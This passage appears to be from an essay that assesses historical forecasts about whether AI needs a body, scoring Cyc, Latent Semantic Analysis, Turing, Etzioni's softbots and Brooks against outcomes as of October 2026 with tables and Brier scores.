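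Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one, a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find patients for clinical studies and explain each choice. Such explanations were a real advantage, because language models still have trouble giving ones that people can trust. But the developers had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface, just as people did to extend the narrow programs that Cyc was supposed to replace.

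The project failed, but some researchers still share its goal. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 32 authors, argues for a new comprehensive store of knowledge. Such a store could well be useful to language models, but that would not make the 1987 forecast correct, because it said that machines needed the store before they could learn much.

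### Learning from text, and Turing's two routes

Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais came much closer to the mechanism that eventually worked. Their program, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), was the one Glenberg and Robertson later criticised. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) trained it on 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students and gave it 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from a standard English test. It got 64.4 per cent right, almost the same as the 64.5 per cent average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

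Each question had four choices, so guessing alone would give 25 per cent. The usual correction is

(0.644 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.525

With this correction, LSA scored about 53 per cent when it represented each word by 300 numbers. It scored only 13 per cent with two or three numbers per word and 16 per cent with the uncompressed table of words and passages.

Landauer and Dumais explained the benefit of compression with a story about three houses. Jack estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. He tells Jill these figures and adds that all three houses stand on one straight road. The two short distances must therefore add up to the long one, so Jill corrects the figures to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Fitting many rough estimates into a limited space can improve all of them. In LSA, "gears" and "brakes" can end up close together even if they seldom occur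 in the same passage, because both occur with "cars". Landauer and Dumais calculated that about three quarters of the program's word knowledge came from passages that didn't contain the words tested.

The match with the college applicants is less exact than it looks. With 80 questions, chance alone could move the score by about 10 percentage points either way, and Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) raised the same concern about results on this test in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*. Landauer and Dumais also tried many model sizes and reported the best result. Still, they concluded only that ordinary text contains enough information for a learner to do well on vocabulary tests. Work with language models has since confirmed this many times.

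They made a bolder claim about reference, writing that "the vast majority of referential meaning may well be inferred" from words alone. They accepted that words must be connected to the world at least occasionally, and suggested adding pictures with and without rabbits to the program's data so that it could link the word "rabbit" to the right ones. This resembles Harnad's proposal to ground some words in the senses and learn the rest from descriptions. Models were later trained in a similar way on captioned pictures. To test whether the vast majority of reference can be inferred from words, researchers could give a text-only model a few captioned pictures and see how many other objects it could then match to their names.

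LSA learned from text without any built-in knowledge of language, and Landauer and Dumais expected it to be powerful only with large amounts of data. They also described an equivalent neural network. But LSA ignored word order, so it represented "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. Landauer and Dumais also did not forecast a machine that could reason or hold a conversation.

Much earlier, Turing ended the 1950 paper that proposed his test by asking where researchers should start. They could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought people should try both. Moravec's later expectation that the two lines of work would meet is bolder, since Turing's advice would have been sensible whichever route succeeded.

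Earlier in the same paper, though, Turing proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, and he thought it could manage without legs and possibly without eyes. He cited as evidence the American writer Helen Keller, who was educated despite losing her sight and hearing in infancy. She is an imperfect example because she could learn through touch, and her teacher spelled words into her hand.

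Turing also forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits would play his game so well that, after five minutes, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly. That didn't happen by 2000. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed a version of the test in 2025, has 405 billion learned values. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much storage as Turing expected.

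### Software as a place to act

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni replied directly to Brooks's "Intelligence without Representation" and *Intelligence without reason*. He accepted that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments in software are cheaper, need less specialised skill, and let researchers concentrate on planning without first solving the mechanics of seeing and moving.

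His group at the University of Washington built "softbots", or software robots, to show what this meant. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes one that worked through a UNIX shell, a program for typing commands to a computer. Its "effectors" included electronic mail and commands for handling and transferring files, and its "sensors" were early internet search tools.

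The coding agents of 2026 work in much the same environment, with a shell, files and an internet connection. Etzioni's point about cost has also held up well. Developers can run thousands of copies of a software environment and reset each one after a failed attempt, which would be impractical with real kitchens. Training models by trial and error is therefore much easier in software.

Etzioni was less accurate about how software agents would become competent. He used softbots to study classical planning problems, such as how to plan with incomplete information. Today's agents got most of their competence from training on text, and only later improved it by acting in software. But his claim was about where to do research, and he could be right about that without knowing which method would work best.

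### Who predicted both the outcome and the mechanism?

| Forecaster | Outcome expected without a body | Mechanism proposed | How the mechanism did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | General intelligence, by implication | Explicit symbols and heuristic search | Search remains useful; explicit symbols did not get there |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | Hand entry, then reading, then discovery | Failed at the first step |
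| Etzioni | Progress on the central problems of AI | Agents that act in software | Useful, but mainly after training on text |
| Landauer and Dumais | Much of what people know about words | Learning from large amounts of text | Close to what worked |
| Turing | An educated machine that can converse | Teaching a machine that starts out like a child | Right about learning, wrong about its scale |

Lenat and Feigenbaum are the clearest example of forecasters who were right that a machine could acquire broad knowledge without a body but wrong about how it would do so. They specifically rejected the method that later succeeded. Landauer and Dumais had nearly the right mechanism but forecast a much narrower ability. Turing came closest to predicting both the mechanism and the ability, but he imagined a teacher who would instruct, reward and punish the machine. He did not imagine a machine that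 would read trillions of words before anyone taught it to answer questions.

These forecasters also had an easier task than Brooks, because a single success could refute him, while they could wait indefinitely for one. The choice of examples may also make their record look better than it was, because people remember Etzioni's reply and the LSA experiments partly for having turned out well. A systematic search would probably find more failures like Cyc.

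### Brooks and Lenat on the same event

Brooks's and Lenat's forecasts are good ones to compare using a Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The full version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper appeared in 1991 in the same volume of the journal Artificial Intelligence as Brooks's "Intelligence without Representation" and Kirsh's criticism of it.

The event is that by October 2026 a system without physical sensors and actuators is competent across a wide range of mental tasks, and it has happened. If we again read Brooks's "necessary" as a probability of 0.05, he scores 0.9025. Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed a "moderate basis" for their three-stage programme, which might correspond to 0.6 for the event. They then score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is much better because lower scores are better. They still score better if Brooks's probability was anywhere from 0.01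 to 0.20 and theirs anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, since his best possible score is then 0.64 and their worst is 0.36.

The comparison changes if the event includes the mechanism. Suppose the event is that such a system becomes competent by building on a large store of hand-entered knowledge, which has not happened. Brooks couldn't consistently have given this a probability above 0.05, because it is a special case of the original event, so he scores at most 0.0025. If Lenat and Feigenbaum gave it 0.5, they score 0.25. Their average over both events is still better than his, at 0.205 against 0.4525. But if a scorer added two more events about hand-entered knowledge, with the same probabilities and the same result, the two sides would tie at 0.2275. A scorer could therefore make either side look better by choosing how many questions to ask about the mechanism.

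### Verdicts

As of October 2026, the opposing claims stand as follows.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Newell and Simon: people can organise a system of explicit symbols to be generally intelligent (literal reading) | Failed |
| Newell and Simon: people can organise a digital computer to be generally intelligent (loose reading) | Still open |
| Newell and Simon: any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a symbol system | Still open |
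| Newell and Simon: symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search | Partly held |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum: a machine can have broad common knowledge without sensing or moving | Held |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum: people must enter a large store of knowledge by hand before a machine can learn much | Failed |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum: hand entry and then reading will give human-level knowledge in about two decades | Failed |
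| Etzioni: AI research does not need robots | Held |
| Etzioni: robots are not a sufficient basis for AI research | Held |
| Landauer and Dumais: text contains enough information to do well on vocabulary tests | Held |
| Landauer and Dumais: most referential meaning can be inferred from words alone | Still open |
| Turing: researchers should try both abstract activities and machines with sense organs | Not scorable |
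| Turing: people can educate a machine that has no legs and perhaps no eyes | Held |
| Turing: by about 2000, interrogators will identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time | Failed |

Newell and Simon's literal claim has no date, so someone could still defend it by asking for more time. But a scorer who allowed that would also have to allow more time for Brooks's claim that layered robots would scale up, which had no date either and failed after a shorter trial with far less money.

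Newell and Simon claimed that every intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. That claim is still open because nobody has finished analysing either the brain or a large language model. Researchers might yet find something inside these networks that behaves like Newell and Simon's expressions. If they did, the hypothesis would have been right about how intelligent machines are organised, even though the attempts to write the symbols by hand had failed.
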